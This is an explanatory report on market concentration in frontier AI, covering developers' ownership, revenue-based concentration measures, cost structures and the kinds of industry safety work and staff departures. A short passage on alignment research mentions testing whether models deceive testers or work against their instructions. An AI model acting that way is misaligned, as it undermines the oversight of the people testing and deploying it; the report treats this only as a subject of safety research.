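# Market concentration in frontier AI and the size of industry safety teams

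## The firms, the layers of the industry and the kinds of safety work

Frontier artificial intelligence is the part of the AI industry that builds frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. This report calls the companies that train them developers. There are few developers, of which most are American, several are Chinese, and one notable developer is European.

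The developers' own employees do much of the work of making frontier models safe. They see a model before outsiders do and have the computers to test it. Experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said that society relies heavily on company executives to judge the risks of their own products. The number of firms competing to build frontier models and the number of people inside those firms who work on safety therefore matter to people who have no stake in the industry.

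### The developers and who controls them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a workable list of nine leading AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven outside experts grades the companies on safety practice, so being listed does not prove that a company's models match the best available.

| Developer | Home country | Who owns or controls it |
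|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic | United States | Public shareholders since November 2026; seven founders hold just over half of the votes, and a trust appoints most of the board |
| Google (its AI unit is Google DeepMind) | United States | Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes |
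| Meta | United States | A listed company in which its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes |
| xAI | United States | SpaceX, whose largest shareholder is Elon Musk |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Alibaba Group, a listed company; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |
| DeepSeek | China | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Z.ai | China | Founders and investors; the company grew out of Tsinghua University |
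| Mistral | France | Founders and investors, among them ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines |

One or two people ultimately control each of Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of SpaceX, as the Miami Herald reported before the rocket company's stock-market listing in June 2026. After the listing, Elon Musk owned 46.4% of SpaceX and the next-largest holder owned 3.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*. Musk's share of the votes may differ.

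OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up structures meant to keep investors from overriding their missions. Both are public benefit corporations, which The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) defines as companies that pledge to balance shareholder interests with the public good.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group, with a minority of the shares. Under the arrangement of October 2025, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation then held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). An obvious weakness of the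 arrangement is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025 the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board without a vote. A second director was also to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

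Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two single shares determine control of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. One carries 50.1% of all votes and belongs to an entity of the seven founders. The other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a majority of the board, four of seven directors by NPR's count, while the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust does not run the company day to day, and the founders can dissolve it if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could in this way ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for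 example, holding a model back for two more months of tests.

### Chips, cloud, models, applications

Economists usually describe the industry as a stack of layers, each of which supplies the next. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models. Cloud companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand, install them in data centres and rent out the computing time. Developers use that time to train models. Chips and data-centre capacity together are known as "compute". The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that answer a bank's customers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds data as a layer between cloud and models, on the grounds that an exclusive deal for a good dataset can shut out rivals much as a shortage of chips can.

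Vertical integration means that one firm owns or controls several of these layers. Google is the clearest example. It designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and office software. The OECD is concerned that such a firm can favour its own products, bundle AI with things customers already buy and make it hard for them to leave.

Companies can also depend on each other without common ownership. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Anthropic depends on cloud companies for customers as well as compute. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Dagens PS, *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering*). All three also invest in Anthropic, supply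 it and compete with it. A count of independent developers that ignores these ties will overstate their independence.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, using a measure such as revenue, users or compute. The usual single number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms. Results depend on the measure, because a firm may lead in users but trail in sales to businesses. They also depend on the layer of the industry, because chips may be far more concentrated than applications.

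Contestability, unlike concentration, describes how easily a new or smaller firm can enter a market and take customers from the leaders. A market with three sellers is highly concentrated, but if a fourth could enter next year and win half the customers, the three have to behave as though they already faced that competitor. The OECD finds some concentration and some contestability in AI models. It calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it, but counts 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number of developers on what it calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8, and developers tend to stay there only for months.

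A model is on the economic frontier if no other model offers better performance at its price, so a cheap model with middling performance can qualify. The eight firms on that frontier may therefore include some that cannot train the world's most capable models, which raise the most serious safety questions.

### Developing a model and deploying it

Developing a model means training it. Engineers run huge amounts of text, images and worked problems through a network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. The result is a very large file, and deploying the model means putting that file to use. A developer may offer the model in its own application, sell access to other software companies, or sell it through another company's cloud. It may also publish the parameters, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough hardware can then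 run or modify the model, and the developer no longer decides who uses it or for what.

Much safety work happens between the two steps, which can be far apart in time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. NPR reports that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards on risky cyber, biological and chemical uses, while Mythos remained limited to selected partners. Anthropic did not have sole control over the release. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute.

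A developer can also deploy a model only to its own staff. The model may then write code and run experiments inside the company without a public launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of such internal use before it becomes widespread.

### Six kinds of work that go by the name of safety

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. A researcher might set up situations that tempt a model to deceive, study the network's internal activity for signs of what drives its answers (interpretability research), or change what the training process rewards. Much of this work produces papers and methods that are not tied to a particular product. For a given release, it produces a modified training recipe and an assessment of how often the model misled its testers or worked against their instructions. Reviewers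 for the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of this kind but questioned how much the field's favoured tools can do, since "detection is not prevention".

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do in the wrong hands or by itself, such as help someone make a pathogen, break into a network or automate AI research. Testers first have to draw the ability out with better prompts, extra tools or further training, because a determined attacker may succeed with a model that failed a half-hearted test. In a human uplift trial, they compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. For a release, these tests establish whether the model has reached a level that requires action under the company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. The finding is of little use unless the company acts on it, and at xAI the Future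 of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy.

Security staff protect the model parameters, the code and the company's networks from theft and tampering, and they build the closed environments in which colleagues test risky models. For a release, they set up access controls and repair flaws. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and Meta's cover catastrophic risks. A company indifferent to safety would still employ many of these people, because its models are among its most valuable assets. Counting the whole security department as safety staff therefore overstates the number of people the company employs for safety.

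Misuse enforcement, which most internet companies call trust and safety, mainly happens after launch. Before a release, staff write the rules of use and build classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers). Afterward, they investigate misuse and ban accounts that break the rules. OpenAI describes some of its investigations in regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. The workload grows with the number of users, so a company can double its enforcement staff and still fall behind.

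Responsible-AI teams, often called ethics teams, deal with fairness, privacy and the effects of products on people and society, and often handle part of the misuse work. They test whether a model treats groups of people differently or reveals personal data, and they press for design changes or warnings in the documentation. Harm to vulnerable users is also partly their concern. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide, and it grades companies on how they respond to such harms.

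Policy staff write the safety framework, prepare the report that accompanies a model and deal with governments. Their work is the hardest of the six kinds to classify, because someone who drafts a rule for pausing a release may work beside someone who lobbies legislators against making such a rule compulsory, and a headcount of "policy" will include both. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

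Staff counts from different companies are comparable only when they cover the same roles. A company with two hundred people in enforcement and three in alignment research can truthfully report more than two hundred safety staff, and so can a company with those numbers reversed.

### Five events that headlines call cuts

News reports usually describe departures of safety staff as "cuts", a word that covers events with quite different effects on capacity, meaning what the remaining staff can get done before a release. Capacity depends on their number and skill, their access to the model, their share of compute and their power to delay a launch.

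A layoff ends jobs for business reasons. It is the most direct evidence of lost capacity, but the number of people laid off is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the team beforehand, the roles affected and any hiring that followed. Losing ten people would end a team of twelve, but might be an ordinary month's turnover in a team of four hundred.

When a company dissolves a safety team and reassigns its members, headcount may not change immediately. But the company may lose the team's shared research plan, the manager who defended it and the compute set aside for it. Former members may continue the same work closer to the product, or they may work to meet launch deadlines and neglect the long-term questions. Only their later assignments would show which happened, and companies rarely publish those.

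Moving a safety team within the reporting structure changes who sets its priorities and who hears its bad news first, even if the team stays the same size. A team that starts reporting to the head of a product may gain influence over the product or lose the freedom to object to it. The move matters most where formal authority is already weak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also wanted OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks internally.

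When people resign, a company loses their experience, and a team leader's departure can lead several others to leave. But the company can refill the posts, so a resignation is weak evidence about the size of a team, even when the person's stated reasons are strong evidence about conditions there. People usually have mixed motives for leaving. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity at the listing, and those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, NPR reported. Some of them may leave in 2027 simply because they can afford to. Silence from people who leave is also hard to interpret, because they may be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids them to criticise the company. Meta has actively enforced one, according to the Future of Life Institute.

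A dismissal ends one person's employment for an alleged fault, and the employer and the employee commonly dispute the reason. It barely changes a team's capacity unless the person was hard to replace, but it may change what colleagues are willing to say, which staff counts don't measure.

Some programmes do not fit just one of these descriptions. According to Infobae, Microsoft offered voluntary departure with financial support to about 60,000 employees in four countries in autumn 2026 and expected fewer than 3,000 to accept. Those who accept choose to leave, as in a resignation, but the company wanted some employees to go, as in a layoff. Without a breakdown by team from Microsoft, the total does not show whether a safety team lost anyone.

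## How concentrated the market for frontier models is

The market for frontier models looks concentrated or crowded depending on the measure. Two developers took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but dozens of companies sell language models, and hundreds of models are available. The lead has changed hands several times since 2023, though among very few firms.

### The index and its threshold

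With s for each firm's percentage share, the formula for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400. A market with a single seller scores 10,000.

Under the current American merger guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. If a merger raises the index by more than 100 points in such a market, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies have to rebut the presumption. Many web pages, including an older Department of Justice document, still give a threshold of 2,500, which the agencies used from 2010 until they lowered it in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The second Trump administration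 kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post, and lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treat them as current.

The threshold falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). For a given number of firms, unequal shares raise the index, so any market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated by this standard.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose five developers take 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5% of an industry's revenue. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950, far above the threshold. Now suppose an analyst instead counts the models each firm lists. This adds three firms that offer models but earn almost nothing from them. If four of the eight firms have 15% of the listed models each and the other four have 10% each, the index is 4 × 225 + 4 × 100 = 1,300. By that count the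 industry isn't highly concentrated, even though three firms take 90% of the revenue.

When market shares are hard to measure, the American agencies may count significant competitors instead. That method suits frontier AI because nobody publishes a full set of revenue shares.

### Revenue

*Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics working paper by Korinek and Vipra (2024), reproduces one early estimate of shares of spending on generative AI. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39%, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. The squares of those shares add up to 2,470, so the index is at least that high once the remaining firms are included. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and its products ran on GPT-4. If the two count as one supplier, with 69%, the index is at least 4,810. Both results are above the threshold.

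The whole market was worth about $3 billion a year in 2023. Anthropic alone took in more than that every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026, so the 2023 market shares are of little use for judging the market today.

Only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have reasonable revenue figures for 2026. Anthropic's come from its share-sale prospectus, as reported by Financial Express in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and by Nolan in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but investors can sue a company that misstates them. OpenAI has filed nothing comparable. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter of the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and the Financial Times verified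 them. OpenAI's latest quarterly figure comes from an anonymous person who knew what the company had told investors, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The second-quarter figures below are estimates worked back from the growth rates in that article.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
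| Third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |

OpenAI earned 74% of the two companies' combined revenue in 2025 and 37% in the third quarter of 2026. These percentages leave out Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, so they aren't market shares.

The two companies also calculate revenue differently. One likely reason is how they treat sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue books $100 of sales and $20 of costs, while one that reports net revenue books $80. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (June 2026), Anthropic's accounting makes its headline figures look larger than those of companies that report net. Anthropic makes almost half its sales through cloud platforms. If the platforms kept a fifth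 of that money, to take an illustrative figure, net reporting would reduce its third-quarter revenue by about $1.6 billion. Anthropic would still be well ahead of OpenAI, but an exact comparison would need both companies' cloud sales on the same basis.

Run rates are weaker evidence because they scale up recent revenue to a year, often by multiplying the latest month by twelve, which is reliable only if revenue stays at that level. Futurum Group gives Anthropic's run rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year, and $47 billion by late May 2026.

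Two figures for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in September 2026 are hard to reconcile. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that it had ended the month at roughly $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The lower figure fits the quarter's revenue better. A twelfth of $70 billion is $5.8 billion. If OpenAI had earned that in September, July and August would have averaged only $2.1 billion each, less than the average month in the previous quarter. The higher figure may include signed contracts that had not yet produced revenue.

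In mid-November, reporters described OpenAI as accelerating while Anthropic slowed. But at the end of that month OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections.

These figures are good enough to test whether revenue is highly concentrated, though too poor to yield market shares. If Anthropic earned $17 billion in the quarter, OpenAI earned $10 billion, and every other seller was too small to affect the index, the HHI would be below 1,800 only if those small sellers together earned more than about $19.5 billion. That is as much as 17 companies would earn if each matched Anthropic's average quarter in 2025. If one large company, such as Google, earned most of the remainder, the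 index would be much higher than 1,800. The market is therefore very probably highly concentrated by revenue.

This test treats chatbot subscriptions and sales to businesses as one market. A competition authority might separate them, and different companies lead in each.

### Users, business customers and usage

OpenAI leads among consumers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the company told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and outsiders cannot check its figures. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Nate Elliott of the market-research firm Emarketer said in June that Claude had a solid base of business users but was not competitive as a consumer platform.

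Anthropic earns most of its revenue from a small number of large customers. In the year to 30 September 2026, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, according to Sacra, a firm that sells research on private companies. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, which made up 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The 40 million figure is not comparable to ChatGPT's weekly user count, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and a single Anthropic customer may be a whole company.

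OpenAI would therefore rank far ahead by number of users, while Anthropic ranks first by revenue. Google is hard to place in either ranking. It is unclear whether a person who reads an AI-written answer above Google's search results should count as a user of a frontier model, and much of the money Google earns from such answers would appear as advertising revenue.

Business spending would be the most useful measure of rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but independent figures are scarce. Menlo Ventures has surveyed 495 American business decision-makers, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes. The survey may be sound, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and gains if buyers believe Anthropic is winning. Survey answers also have to be converted into dollars, and a few very large customers can distort the result. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its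 revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Software companies usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Model developers charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Usage share can be measured by counting the tokens each developer's models process, but a developer could lead on this measure and earn very little, because tokens from small models cost far less than tokens from frontier models. Software agents further complicate the comparison, because an agent that works on one task for hours may use more tokens than a great many people asking a chatbot short questions.

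The closest published substitute for data on API usage is revenue from metered sales, in which customers pay for what they use. Anthropic expects these sales to remain the substantial majority of its revenue, but has warned investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. A customer who pays by use can move work to a rival more easily than one who has prepaid for several years, provided its software does not depend on how one particular model behaves. A few companies can therefore hold most of the revenue and still face real pressure to keep their customers.

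### More developers and lower prices

The OECD indicators show a more crowded market than the revenue figures do. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language-model developers grew about fivefold, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The average developer went from offering two or three models to nearly ten. Much of the growth in choice therefore came from developers offering more models each, so a concentration index based on models can be misleading.

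The OECD now counts eight developers on its economic frontier. It places models there by quality, measured with a weighted index of common benchmarks, and by price, measured as the cost per token through cloud access. The data come from Artificial Analysis, a private company that tests models. Eight firms of equal size would score 1,250 on the HHI, below the threshold, but these eight do not have equal revenue.

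The OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which counts a better model at the same price as a price cut, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a fall of roughly half each year. The index fell in every market segment and use that the OECD examined, including coding. An agent uses many more tokens per task than a chatbot, so a company that switches to agents may pay more in total even as each token gets cheaper.

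OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. This is some evidence of competition, though a monopolist with falling costs might cut its prices too. Stronger evidence is that developers appeared to keep little of the savings from falling costs. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought in 2024 that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, a textbook case in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until price equals cost.

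By late 2026 the two largest independent developers were losing money at very different rates. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI, which had cut prices aggressively, lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure, Gulf News reported. OpenAI's losses mean that investors are paying for part of what its customers receive, but they include research and the training of future models, so they do not prove that the company sells each answer below cost.

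Prices held down in this way may rise when investors want a return or when weaker rivals leave. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, lists predatory pricing among the ways a leading developer could keep others out. The firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, then raises its prices. Korinek and Vipra found it hard to tell this strategy from ordinary investment in a young industry with high fixed costs. A price cut that may be a sign of competition now could therefore lead to concentration later.

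### New models and new leaders

The top model can change often while the leading company rarely does. If OpenAI replaces its own top model with a better one, for example, it is still the leader. Counting each new top model as a change of leader would therefore greatly exaggerate the competition between companies.

Korinek and Vipra track leadership with the LMSYS leaderboard, which shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The votes produce a score for each model, calculated in the same way as a chess rating. A difference of Δ points translates into a chance of winning the next comparison:

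P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

On 4 November 2024, OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, Google DeepMind's had 1,303, xAI's had 1,290 and Anthropic's had 1,286. The 37-point gap between the top two gave OpenAI's model a 55.3% chance of beating Google DeepMind's. All four companies had released or updated their leading model within the previous three months, and with gaps this small, one good release could change the order.

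OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times between March 2023 and November 2024, so its own releases account for much of the turnover among models. Other firms took first place less often. Anthropic held it briefly in March 2024, and Google DeepMind displaced OpenAI in early August, but OpenAI regained it each time. The lead passed between firms at least four times in 20 months, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies that Korinek and Vipra name as having held it up to November 2024. xAI had come close within 17 months of its founding, which they take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can contest the market, though very few people can spend that much.

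The OECD's newer data also show turnover at the economic frontier, where both established technology companies and specialised laboratories lose their places. A developer that loses its place has not necessarily left the industry and may return with its next model.

Leaderboards are also a weak guide to questions of safety because LMSYS voters judge whether they like an answer, and a model that writes pleasant emails may be no better than its rivals at finding flaws in software. Korinek and Vipra's ranking also covers only publicly available models. Observer reported that Anthropic released two variants of the same model on 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to vetted organisations. When developers hold back their most capable systems, a public ranking can make firms look evenly matched even if one is well ahead.

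### Open-weight models and national concentration

Open-weight models reduce concentration in a way that revenue shares don't measure. Meta earned nothing directly from the Llama models it gave away, so they had no revenue share however many people ran them. The OECD finds that free models have lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on established developers' prices. Whether these models give customers a real alternative to frontier models depends on how far behind they are.

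In 2023, Vipra and Korinek judged that open models tended to trail the most powerful commercial ones. By November 2024, the gap on the LMSYS leaderboard was modest. Llama 3.1 scored 1,267, well above the original GPT-4's 1,186, and OpenAI's leading model had about a 60% chance of beating it. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Open models therefore took at most 16 months to match the original GPT-4, since another may have done so before Llama 3.1.

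That estimate covers one past generation of models and is based on which models people preferred in ordinary conversation. The lag could be longer for autonomous work or advanced cyber skills. The lag matters for safety as well as prices because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. If open-weight models catch up within a year or so, a developer that restricts a dangerous capability delays public access to it by only about that long.

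The market is also concentrated by country, which a count of developers does not show. Three of the four laboratories at the top of the November 2024 leaderboard were American, and the fourth, Google DeepMind, is a British and American unit of an American company. Chinese developers, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba's Qwen, ranked close behind. In 2026 the OECD found that developers in the United States or China had built the overwhelming majority of leading models. A French or Brazilian company may have many models to choose from but depend on two countries for nearly all the best ones.

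The OECD estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of the other OECD countries. The markets for the chips and cloud computing that frontier models depend on are even more concentrated than the market for the models.

### From one leader to several

The economists Vipra and Korinek described two quite different markets within 14 months. In September 2023 they saw OpenAI as the clear leader. They expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can, but expected lively competition among models behind the frontier. To show OpenAI's lead, they used estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023, based on data from Similarweb, which sells traffic estimates. Such data don't count people who use a model only through other software.

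In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition. Sixteen laboratories had produced models that scored above the original GPT-4. But GPT-4 was by then 20 months old and scored 154 points below OpenAI's newest model, which would have beaten it in about 71% of comparisons. Far fewer laboratories had models that scored close to the newest one. OpenAI also still had a large lead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra continued to warn that large economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

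Events since then support parts of both papers. OpenAI did not become a monopolist, and in 2026 it lost its lead in revenue to a company that had sold only $41 million of services in 2023. But that company was already one of the top four in 2024. This outcome is also consistent with the 2023 paper, which predicted either a single producer of leading models or a small number of them.

"Oligopoly with changing leaders" is a fair description of the market in late 2026. A few firms are large enough that each one's choices affect the others, and none of them can count on staying in front. Customers get better models and lower prices as a result. But a change of leader, such as Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in sales, does not add an organisation to the small group that decides how to test and release the most capable systems.

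A better measurement would need revenue from frontier models under one accounting rule, with Google's and Meta's separated from the rest of their businesses. It would also need data on usage of each developer's models, including open-weight models that companies run on their own machines, and on how often customers switch. Anthropic's stock-market listing, covered in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), now requires it to publish regular accounts. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so until then any comparison between the two will rely on filed figures for Anthropic and leaked ones for OpenAI.

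## Why few firms can build frontier models, and who controls chips, cloud and access

A frontier model costs a great deal to create and comparatively little to run, which favours the developer with the most customers. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost into three parts. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns from a huge body of text, is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before selling anything, and it stays the same however many people use the model. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Inference, running the finished model to answer requests, is a variable cost because every answer uses computing time.

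### How sales volume changes the cost of a token

The average cost of a token is the fixed cost divided by output, plus the cost of running the model for one more token:

average cost = F / Q + c

F is the cost of creating the model, Q is the number of tokens the developer sells before replacing it, and c is the running cost per token.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. If the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 to the cost of each million, for an average cost of $12. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds only $1, and the average cost falls to $3. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of those sales would have to charge four times as much to break even.

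Real volumes can be much larger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that customers were putting almost 32 billion tokens a minute through the company's own models, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). At that volume, about 16,800 trillion tokens a year, a $1 billion training bill adds about six cents per million tokens. A developer with 1% of Google's volume would have to add about $6 per million. The six-cent figure is somewhat too low, because Google's total covers several models, each with its own training bill.

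Fixed costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years. Chips became cheaper over that time, so spending on training compute grew only about threefold a year. The research group Epoch estimated that the compute for Gemini Ultra, Google's top model of 2023, cost $130 million. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in development would cost about $1 billion each, and he predicted that the cost would reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Developers rarely publish what they spend, and most outside estimates cover only the final training run, not the trial runs that led to it.

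The fixed cost also limits how many developers a market can support. A developer that charges p per token breaks even when it sells F / (p − c) tokens. If the invented model sells at $4 per million tokens, its developer needs to sell 500 trillion to break even, so a market of 3,000 trillion can support six such firms. If the training cost triples and nothing else changes, each firm needs to sell 1,500 trillion, and the market can support two.

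The market is growing along with training costs. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the required investment or the expected profits would rise faster. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about six times their average quarter in 2025. Their sales grew faster than the historical threefold rise in training costs, which helps explain why the industry has not yet shrunk to one or two firms. Another reason is that investors have been willing to cover losses, though that could end sooner than the growth in sales.

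### One model for many products

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make one each. A model that can write software can also edit a letter, plan a holiday or answer a bank's customers. If pre-training costs $1 billion and adapting the model to each use costs $20 million, one developer can serve ten uses for $1.2 billion, while ten developers that each trained their own model would spend $10.2 billion.

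Korinek and Vipra expect these savings to be very large, but they infer this from how the models work and have not measured it. The advantage may be limited because customers often own the data needed for a specialised use. A hospital with its own treatment records, or a manufacturer with its own production history, could adapt a model from any of several developers and keep much of the benefit.

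### Advantages that may reinforce themselves

A popular model gives its developer records of what people ask and which answers they accept. Training on these records can improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this feedback real but say that user data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can gain more from extra data than the leader if the value of additional data falls quickly enough.

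*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers a more pessimistic theory. It compares how strongly usage improves a model with how fast the data lose their value. If the ratio of the first to the second is above a certain threshold, the leader's advantage grows until the market tends towards natural monopoly, even if nobody behaves anticompetitively. This result follows from the equations, but the claim that real developers are above the threshold is a conjecture. The revenue leader changed in 2026, which counts against the idea that the industry had already crossed the threshold when OpenAI had by far the most users.

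The scarcity of talent is better documented. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Researchers want enough compute to test their ideas, so developers use access to compute to recruit them. A new firm often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. These figures show that skilled people are scarce outside the companies, but not how many potential competitors failed for lack of them.

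AI systems may also speed up their makers' research. A developer whose best model is available only to its own staff could use it to finish the next model sooner and widen its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In 2024 they pointed to Google's statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Google measured this share itself, and the figure does not show how much faster the research went, because writing code is only one part of research and somebody has to check the result. The idea that a leader could leave everyone else behind this way remains a conjecture. If true, it would be the strongest of these forces, because the advantage would not depend on customers.

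### What helps smaller firms catch up

A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of the fixed cost, because it pays to adapt and run the model but not to pre-train it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls the leaders' advantage largely illusory, arguing that each extra dollar of training buys a smaller lead over open models and that the main training data are on the public internet. Its best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, whose training cost it puts at about a thousandth of the sum Amodei had predicted.

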